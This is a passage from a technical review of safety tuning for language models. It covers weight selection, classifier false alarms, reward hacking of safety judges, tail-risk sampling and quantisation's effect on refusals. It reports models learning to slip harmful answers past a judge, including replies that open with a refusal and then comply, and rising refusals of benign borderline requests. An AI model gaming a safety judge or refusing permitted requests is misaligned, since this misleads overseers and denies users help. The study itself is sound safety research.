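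The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of how many weights to train, the paper reports HarmBench rates of 10.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 9.1% for Llama 3 8B after SET with CB-Safety on 1% of the weights, roughly twice the rates in the table for the same set-up.

GPT-4o, which had no part in the ranking, judged the answers, and the test requests came from different collections, so the result does not depend on the judge that supplied the gradient. But GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for complete compliance, counted as a successful attack. An answer rated 4 contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request. If training moved answers from 5 to 4, the attack success rate would fall even though the answers still contained prohibited content.

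The paper reports no repeated runs, human ratings or tests of whether the model refuses harmless requests. Those tests matter most for CB-Safety, because it trains the model only on refusals, and a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Protecting the selected weights

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) fine-tunes a safety-trained model for another task. Such fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, even when the data are harmless. SPA therefore trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest Expected Safety Impact.

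Qi and colleagues adapted three models to news classification, medical questions and school maths, training for about 1,000 steps on each task. Each cell in the last two columns lists the three attack success rates, in percent, after training on these tasks, in that order.

| Model and test | Before | SPA | Random 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | 15.0 | 15.8 / 16.1 / 15.6 | 25.4 / 24.1 / 26.1 |
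| Llama 3 8B, WildJailbreak | 30.5 | 32.4 / 32.2 / 32.3 | 46.8 / 46.2 / 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 32.0 | 33.1 / 33.0 / 32.6 | 42.3 / 41.2 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 58.0 | 60.0 / 59.8 / 59.9 | 74.6 / 73.9 / 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 13.0 | 14.1 / 14.0 / 13.1 | 22.6 / 21.8 / 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 36.0 | 37.9 / 37.8 / 37.9 | 51.9 / 51.3 / 52.8 |

According to the abstract, SPA keeps the loss of safety within 1%. On HarmBench the rate rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, which roughly fits the claim, but on WildJailbreak it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Both increases are far smaller than with randomly chosen weights, and the models learned the new tasks at least as well. However, SPA only limits the damage from later training, and none of the models became safer than it was at the start.

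Neither intervention tests whether training a generator on a classifier's gradient itself can make its text less harmful. The closest tests are still GRADE-STE's on sentiment and the small DRAKES experiment on toxic text.

### What a lower classifier score can hide

When harmful text becomes rare, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a generator's texts are toxic, the classifier flags 9.9% of all texts, and about nine in ten flags are correct. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, the classifier still flags 1.1% of texts, but only about one flag in twelve is correct. The share of texts flagged understates the improvement, and further training to reduce it would mostly remove harmless text.

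Welbl, Glaese and colleagues observed this pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering its activations. Human raters also rated the resulting text less toxic, and their average ratings mostly followed Perspective's scores. But after strong interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false alarms. In one model trained on strictly filtered data, 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

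The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents and reduced the model's ability to predict text about some groups more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions of it worsened the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, although the model was already worse at predicting the former before filtering.

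The measures of toxicity had a similar bias. With prompts in African American English, the filtered model's probability of toxicity was 0.22, compared with 0.14 for white-aligned English, although human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both. Welbl and colleagues did not train the generator with a classifier's gradient, but such training would probably have the same side effects, because it makes the generator less likely to produce any text the classifier scores as toxic, including harmless mentions of a minority group.

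A generator can also lower its harm score by becoming less useful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a judge that counts needless refusals and short stock refusals as failures. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), training against a toxicity classifier led to repetitive text, which the paper attributes to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of a fluency term.

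### Harm in the classifier's blind spot

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked a safety judge's mistakes during training. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns a probability of harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and for harmful requests the reward was one minus Jev's probability. GRPO uses only the judge's scores, so the results concern overfitting to a judge, not surrogate gradients. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the training outputs but did not affect the reward.

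Lee and colleagues define a confident miss as a harmful answer that Jev classifies as safe with at least 93% confidence. By Qwen3Guard's labels, confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly so in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. Jev's scores would therefore have exaggerated the improvement.

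Rounding Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1 gave a worse result, with confident misses rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. Yet the HarmBench attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so training would have looked successful on that benchmark alone. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the increase in confident misses was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, though gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change there. Advice of this kind may be hard for automated judges in general to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence.

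A second judge can miss the same harmful answers as the first. When Lee and colleagues used an open classifier, WildGuard, for the reward, gpt-oss found more harmful answers that WildGuard had confidently labelled safe at the end of both runs. In one run, these misses rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers. Most of the additional misses opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, and by its labels the rate of misses stayed flat.

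Human raters' final label was harmful for only 13.3% of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial. But the raters also labelled ten confidently passed answers as harmful, and two recent frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of the ten. The raters often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

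*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges on answers to adversarial prompts and found that their accuracy was close to chance on average. The human raters had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample was much harder to judge than ordinary output. Even so, the judges' false alarms considerably inflated some published attack success rates. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that human raters rejected, so a majority vote would not have corrected those errors.

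### Harmful answers that a single sample misses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models with safety training. For each request, they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable token, and sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

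| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

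An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and the more answers it checks, the more likely it is to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of that size. Some of the increase in the table may come from such errors. For each request, the probability of a harmful answer is a better measure than whether one ever appeared, because a rare false alarm changes that probability only slightly.

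Plain sampling takes too long to estimate such small probabilities for many requests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 2 in the altered version, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If 500 answers are sampled from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none are harmful. If 500 are sampled from the altered version, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, the correct probability.

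In experiments by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates become noisy if the altered model's harmful answers differ too much from the original's. Angell and colleagues reduce this noise by mixing the two models.

They also found that rewording a request, with no intention to deceive, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability when another user words the request differently.

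To predict risk across many requests, let F be the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ.

If 1% of requests exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will too. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the risk for the other 70%. But a random split probably puts versions of the same original request in both parts, which makes the prediction easier than for new requests.

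Rare harmful outputs are a particular concern after tuning with a KL penalty. In the earlier two-token example with a saturated classifier, even the best solution had a harmful probability of about 0.00005. A set of 25 samples would almost never contain a harmful token, but a set of 10,000 would contain at least one more than a third of the time.

### A decisive test

A fair experiment would train copies of one reference model against the same harm classifier, with the same prompts and the same amount of computing time. Some copies would be trained with a straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient and others with the score-function estimator. Comparing both groups with the original model would show whether training reduced harm, and comparing them with each other would show whether the straight-through gradient helped.

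The methods should be compared at equal KL divergence from the reference model, since a method can reduce harm by changing the text more. Training each method with several values of the penalty coefficient β would give a curve of harm against KL divergence. The earlier calculation for GRADE-STE gives a lower limit for these curves. If 5% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are harmful, removing them all takes a divergence of only about 0.05, so a generator with a much larger divergence has changed more than its harmful answers.

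All test outputs should consist of hard tokens sampled from the full vocabulary at the temperature users will get. By conventional statistical standards, distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% requires roughly 4,700 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so a test that uses them would need more. Importance sampling could help estimate the rates of even rarer harms.

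A judge that took no part in training would score the answers, and human raters who don't know which model wrote them would check a random sample of both its flags and its passes. The corrected harm rate is

flagged share × harmful share of flags + passed share × harmful share of passes.

Harmful answers that a judge passes are easy to neglect. If the judge flags 1% of answers and half of those flags are correct, the flagged answers add 0.5 percentage points to the harmful-answer rate. If one in 500 of the passed answers is harmful, they add about 0.2 points more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that are correct, which removes false alarms but leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed.

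The raters would also assess fluency, and the prompts would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because safety training can make a model refuse those too. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 24.0% to about 5%, but its refusal rate on borderline requests that a model should answer rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other.

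Two training runs of Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in the random seed ended with attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3%. Two seeds are too few when results vary this much. A difference between gradient estimators would have to hold across more seeds, and across several checkpoints of each run, before one could attribute it to the estimator.

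## Does quantising a safety-tuned generator bring harmful outputs back?

Developers usually test the safety of a full-precision model, but many people run a 4-bit version of it on a phone or laptop. The quantised version can be more harmful because rounding changes the weights. Some quantisation methods also retrain the model, and the training data can weaken its refusals. If gradients pass through the rounding during this retraining, errors in the surrogate gradient could make the model even less safe.

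Rounding, the training data and the surrogate gradient could each bring harmful outputs back, and each needs a separate test. Comparing a finished model with a rounded copy measures the effect of rounding, while training a full-precision copy on the same data measures the effect of the data. Testing the surrogate gradient would require training two quantised copies that differ only in that gradient, which none of the studies below does.

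### Rounding a finished model

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested rounding alone, without training the models through it, across 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. AWQ and GPTQ, two post-training methods, produced 11 of the 4-bit versions. Most of the others use GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, at various bit widths.

After quantisation, models often refused far fewer harmful AdvBench requests. Refusal rates fell by 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ in Llama 3.2 1B, by 23 and 21 in Llama 3.2 3B, and by 16 and 12 in Mistral 7B. These figures seem to come from matching typical refusal phrases. With Gemma 3 12B as an automated judge, the changes were somewhat smaller, at most 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. With Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, the judged changes were at most 2.7 points.

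In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by at least ten points while text quality rose or fell by no more than two points. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved these seven. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of these classifications changed.

Rounding may not explain the whole effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, similarity to reference answers rose by more than eight points with both AWQ and GPTQ. Rounding error would not normally improve answers that much, so the quantised versions may have differed from their baseline in some other way, such as the prompt format.

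Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, also rounded finished models without retraining them. In one test, the model had to continue a reply that already began with a few compliant words. In the other, it answered disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and began its own reply. The table shows the percentage-point change after 4-bit rounding in the share of replies that an automated judge, Qwen2.5-14B, rated harmful.

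| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. Llama-3.2-3B also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, by 5.7 points, so its drop is not purely a gain in safety.

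The judge missed many harmful replies. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version produced them, and estimated that the rate of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose by 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

In the first test, rounding to eight bits changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. The changes went in both directions, so the share of answers judged harmful moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A few answers turning harmful after rounding is therefore weak evidence that rounding makes outputs more harmful overall.

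### Is rounding more harmful than random noise?

Kaya tested whether the pattern of the rounding error matters or only its size. Rounding adds an error matrix E to the original weights W, and Kaya reversed E, rescaled it, or replaced it with random errors of the same size. Three of the random versions shuffled the entries of E within small groups, and three used Gaussian noise.

| Error added to W | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, own reply |
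|---|---|---|
| −E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| E/2 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| E (the 4-bit model) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Range of six random errors | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

Kaya concludes that the effect depends on the specific rounding error. However, any small change to the weights, including random noise, should have a roughly proportional effect, and reversing the sign of the change should reverse the effect. Kaya's conclusion therefore doesn't show that rounding errors are a special kind of error.

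The Llama result is also not far outside the random range. The six random versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the distance is nearly three standard deviations. Kaya's confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between random errors. Rounding may therefore act like one more random draw, which can make a given model either safer or more harmful.

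With half the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B gave almost the same probabilities to ordinary text, but the share of requests it complied with had already fallen by 5.8 points. This supports Kadadekar's conclusion that a quality check cannot replace a safety test.

The two studies agree that Q4_K_M had little effect, but they disagree about Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points with both methods. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and found that compliance fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ. The requests may explain part of the difference, since Kadadekar used plain requests and Kaya used disguised ones. Different software can also produce different rounding errors from the same method.

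A third study found smaller effects in English. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without retraining the models. On two English sets of harmful requests, AWQ and GPTQ changed the attack success rate by less than three percentage points. But GPTQ reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's safe answers to Arabic requests from 31.9% to 15.3%. Part of that drop may come from answers that no longer made sense, because the judge put those in a separate category.

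### The effect of retraining data

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared quantisation methods with and without retraining, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ involves no retraining. AQLM rounds the model and then adjusts the remaining continuous parameters. QLoRA fixes the rounded weights and trains small full-precision matrices added to them. Neither AQLM nor QLoRA needs a derivative for the rounding. LLM-QAT does, because it updates latent weights (the stored full-precision values) and rounds them at every step, normally with a straight-through gradient.

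The table gives the attack success rate of the 4-bit Llama model on AdvBench, in percent. The original model's rate was 0.3%.

| Method | Harmless data | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision training | not tested | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 71.2 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 85.3 | 95.7 |

Most of the harm in the last two columns comes from the data, because full-precision training on the same examples raised the rate to 50% and 80%. The quantised models were 21 to 35 points worse with ten examples and 2 to 15 points worse with 100. For Gemma, the rate after 100 examples was 70.0% at full precision and between 66.0% and 75.9% at four bits.

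The harmless data lack this full-precision comparison, but the results at other bit widths help to separate the causes. These are the Llama model's attack success rates in percent:

| Bit width | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 |
| 4 bits | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 |
| 3 bits | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 |
| 2 bits | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 |

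For the three methods with retraining, the rates of harmful output at eight and four bits differ by less than two points. The gap should be much larger if rounding caused most of the harm, because each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, making the error at eight bits about a sixteenth of the error at four. Retraining is therefore the more likely cause in these models at four and eight bits, while rounding clearly matters at two and three bits.

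These results don't suggest that the surrogate gradient is the main problem. LLM-QAT, the method that normally uses one, had the lowest rate of the three on harmless data. But the methods differ in many other ways, and LLM-QAT did worse than AQLM with 100 harmful examples. The surrogate gradient could have an indirect effect. If latent weights oscillate around a rounding threshold, their final rounded values depend partly on chance, and Kaya's results suggest that such differences can change how often a model refuses.

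AWQ's attack success rate of 42.4% comes from a harder test that varies the sampling settings. On this test, the full-precision Llama model's rate ranged from 18% to 30%, and was 25.1% at the setting where AWQ reached 42.4%. Quantising therefore added about 17 percentage points. Comparing 42.4% with the original 0.3% would wrongly suggest an increase of 42 points.

The 8-bit results also conflict with other studies. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 19.2% for LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method without retraining, whereas Al Hakim and colleagues found that it changed attack success rates by at most 2.2 points on their two English collections. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Chen and colleagues' system prompt told the model always to follow instructions. If they measured the original 0.3% with a milder prompt, part of the increase would come from the prompt.

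### Patching a quantised model

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues propose, retrains a quantised model to answer more like the original:

1. For each prompt, the original and the quantised model both write an answer. The method labels the original's answer as preferred and the other as rejected.
2. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient and ignoring the sign, where the gradient comes from the log-probability of an answer. The 60% of weights with the highest scores count as safety-critical, and the method periodically recalculates this selection.
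3. It trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is a correction to the weights. A mask limits the updates to the safety-critical part.
4. It rounds the correction and adds it to the quantised weights.

The training loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is lower when the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. The answers are fixed text, so no gradient passes through a sampled token. Gradients must pass through the rounding in step 4 to reach A and B, but Chen and colleagues do not say which substitute derivative they use.

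With harmless data, Q-resafe reduced the 4-bit Llama model's attack success rate to 1.8% and Gemma's to 10.1%, close to the original rates of 0.3% and 9.2%. With ten harmful examples, the Llama rate was 13.5%, compared with 71% to 85% for the other retrained models. At two bits with harmless data, the Llama rate was still 12.4%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from preference training, because DPO worked equally well without selecting weights. Starting from a QLoRA model, Q-resafe and ordinary DPO both reached a harmful output rate of 2.4%. Q-resafe, which selects weights, took 1.2 GPU hours, while ordinary DPO took 3.8. Updating only the top 20% of weights left the rate at 13.9%.

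The patched models kept their scores on two general benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests for needless refusals of harmless requests.

### Changing how the model is rounded

A developer can also try to preserve safety during quantisation instead of repairing the model afterwards. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) leave the original weights unchanged and train a transformation T to apply before rounding. A layer that multiplies its input X by W can equally compute (WT)(T⁻¹X). T cancels out when nothing is rounded, but with rounding, the choice of T determines which errors occur.

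Let p be the token probabilities of the safety-tuned model, r those of the earlier pre-trained model, and q those of the quantised model. The loss is

KL(p, q) − α · KL(r, q).

The first term pulls the quantised model towards the safety-tuned one, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained one. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75. They calculate the first term on the 500 tokens to which the safety-tuned model assigns the highest probability, and the second on the 500 tokens where p and r differ most. Without this restriction, a large α made perplexity explode, because the second term has no upper limit.

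The gradient has to pass through the rounding step to reach T, presumably using a straight-through derivative. The method calibrates on 128 samples of ordinary text, so it needs no harmful examples.

Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to four bits. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, accuracy was:

| Model | Full precision | Best rival method | Contrastive alignment loss |
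|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

These scores do not measure how often the models write harmful text, and a model can lose the ability to pick the right option on a test but still refuse harmful requests. In the experiments by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7%, but raised its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests, only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

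Critical weight protection, the method that Al Hakim and colleagues propose, leaves the most important weights unrounded. It calculates each weight's average squared gradient for a safety loss, I_safe, and for ordinary text, I_general, and gives it the score

I_safe − β · I_general.

A similar score measures each weight's importance for fairness, and the method ranks weights by the sum of the two scores. It computes the gradients on fixed text and uses them only for ranking, so no gradient passes through the rounding.

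By default, the method keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to four. That averages 11.2 bits per weight, so the model is almost three times as large as a fully 4-bit version. The attack success rates in percent, in the order original, AWQ, and AWQ with protection, were:

| Model | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4 / 8.0 / 6.6 | 9.3 / 8.7 / 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 / 6.0 / 4.3 | 9.7 / 9.0 / 7.3 |
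| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 / 3.6 / 3.3 | 12.7 / 14.0 / 10.0 |

AWQ had reduced safety only slightly on these tests, so there was little to restore. The largest gains were in other languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 31.9% of Arabic requests before quantisation, 24.7% with AWQ and 89.1% with protection. Preserving the original weights does not explain why the protected model was so much safer than the original.

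Al Hakim and colleagues also tested Q-resafe's weight score in their own method. They conclude that their score works better, but the safety results on Llama-3.1-8B are mixed. Q-resafe's score gave lower attack success rates on Do-Not-Answer at all three protection levels, while their own score gave lower rates on HEx-PHI.

### Using quantisation to undo harmful fine-tuning

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address harm that comes from fine-tuning, not from rounding. In the original safety-tuned model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, and fine-tuning blurs this difference. Q-realign tries to restore it while quantising the fine-tuned model:

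1. A simple linear classifier for each layer learns to separate the two kinds of request from the original model's activations.
2. The method quantises the fine-tuned model with adjustable scaling and clipping parameters.
3. For harmless requests, it trains these parameters to keep each layer's output close to its value before rounding.
4. For harmful requests, it trains them to move the activations towards the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tends to refuse.

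For a harmful request with classifier score s, the loss in step 4 is log(1 + e^(−s)). This is about 3.05 at s = −3, which is on the wrong side of the boundary, and 0.05 at s = 3. Training the parameters requires passing gradients through the rounding, again presumably with a straight-through derivative. The classifiers read activations, so no gradient has to pass through generated text.

The experiments used eight bits for weights and activations. After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, the models had the following harmful scores on AdvBench requests:

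| Model | Fine-tuned | After Q-realign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% |

Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The main comparisons do not include an ordinary 8-bit version of the fine-tuned models, so they cannot separate the effect of rounding from that of the safety objective. Eight-bit rounding had little effect in most other tests, so the objective probably produced most of the improvement.

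### Safety tuning that tolerates changes to the weights

Another possibility is to make the full-precision model less sensitive to small changes before anyone quantises it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) proposes zeroth-order optimisation for this purpose. Such methods estimate a gradient from loss values alone, without backpropagation. A common version draws a random direction u, measures the loss f at w + σu and w − σu, and uses

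[f(w + σu) − f(w − σu)] / (2σ) · u.

With Gaussian u, this averages to the gradient of the expected loss after adding random noise of size σ to the weights. Training therefore favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Suppose two minima both have zero loss, but one is narrow, with curvature 100, and the other is wide, with curvature 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.5 to the expected loss at the narrow minimum and only 0.005 at the wide one.

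This could plausibly help zeroth-order safety tuning survive quantisation, but the protection depends on the size and direction of the change to the weights. In Kaya's models, 4-bit rounding typically changed a weight matrix by about 9% of its norm, which may be larger than the noise used in training. Kaya cites *Aligned but Fragile* among studies in which noise weakens safety, but notes that those studies did not match their noise to a quantiser's error. A model that tolerates random noise on average could still respond badly to the specific rounding error that quantisation introduces.

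## When do methods without a surrogate gradient serve better?

Zeroth-order optimisation needs only loss values, so it works even though sampling and rounding lack a useful derivative. The most common methods for tuning language models, PPO, GRPO and DPO, avoid the problem by treating a finished text as fixed and differentiating only its log-probability, as pre-training does.

### Training on finished text

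PPO (proximal policy optimisation) builds on the score-function estimator. The generator writes a batch of texts, a judge scores them, and each token gets an advantage A, which estimates how much better than expected the result was. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished text. PPO often uses each batch for several updates, so it multiplies A by ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. It then maximises

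min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by a fifth.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) needs no value model. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it computes the advantage. The generator writes a group of answers to each prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of eight is harmful and gets a reward of 0, while the others get 1, the advantage is −2.65 for the harmful answer and 0.38 for each of the others.

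DPO, which Q-resafe uses to repair quantised models, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β[log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b))]).

DPO trains the generator on recorded preferences, without generating text or running a judge during training. It uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, where P(y) is proportional to Q(y) · exp(−f(y)/β). Solving for the harm score f(y) gives −β log(P(y)/Q(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The generator's probabilities therefore imply a harm score for each answer, and the constant cancels when we compare two answers. DPO fits these implied scores to the preferences.

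### Bias, noise and the choice of judge

The plain score-function estimator is unbiased, but PPO's clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation both introduce bias. In the two-token problem, GRPO's bias never makes the update raise the harmful token's probability. If h is the share of harmful tokens in a group, the estimated gradient with respect to the logit difference is √(h(1 − h)), so the update makes the harmful token less likely whenever the group contains both tokens. Straight-through makes it more likely on 99% of draws when p = 0.01. However, GRPO's gradient is zero when all the tokens in a group are identical, and at p = 0.01 about 92% of groups of eight contain only harmless tokens.

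Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. With large groups, a prompt with 1% harmful answers gets about five times the weight of a prompt with 50%. That may suit safety tuning, but the division can also magnify meaningless differences. If a classifier's scores for eight harmless answers range only from 0.001 to 0.002, their advantages are as large as if the scores ranged from 0 to 1. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by setting a minimum value for the standard deviation.

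DPO avoids the problem of rare harm because developers can collect harmful answers deliberately. However, it learns only from the answers in its preference pairs, so the model may still produce kinds of harm that are missing from them.

| | PPO and GRPO | DPO | Surrogate gradient through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | from clipping and rescaling | none for its own loss, which depends on the pairs | average can point the wrong way |
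| Noise | high, especially for rare harm and long texts | from the choice of pairs | often lower, but a long chain of derivatives can raise it |
| Models needed in training | generator, reference and judge; PPO adds a value model | generator and reference | generator, reference and classifier |
| Classifier's vocabulary | any | no classifier needed | must match the generator's or be translated |
| Possible judges | anything that returns a score | anything that can compare two answers | differentiable classifiers only |

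The difference in memory depends on the number of models and also on whether they must be in memory at the same time. PPO and GRPO can score all the texts first and remove the judge from memory before updating the generator, or they can use a judge on another company's servers. Training with a surrogate gradient requires keeping the intermediate results of both the classifier and the generator in memory at once.

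Human ratings fit DPO best, since people can compare the pairs before training starts. PPO and GRPO need a score for each new text, so developers usually train a reward model on human ratings and use its scores.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* compares several methods on GPT-2 Large with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, dist-2 and dist-3 are the shares of two-token and three-token sequences that are distinct, so higher values mean more varied text.

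| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | dist-2 | dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

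Quark sorts the generator's own texts by score, labels them accordingly and trains on them with the ordinary language-modelling loss. LTLA, the paper's method, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It uses a small statistical model to estimate how toxic the rest of the text would become after each candidate token, and adjusts that token's probability based on the estimate. This makes generation about 14% slower.

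All three training methods roughly halved the average maximum toxicity, but their texts were less varied and had lower perplexity than the untuned model's. The paper interprets this combination as a sign of collapse onto a few safe continuations. Lower variety can reduce the average maximum, because 25 similar continuations have a maximum close to their average. But the probability of toxicity also fell by more than 80%, and lower variety alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

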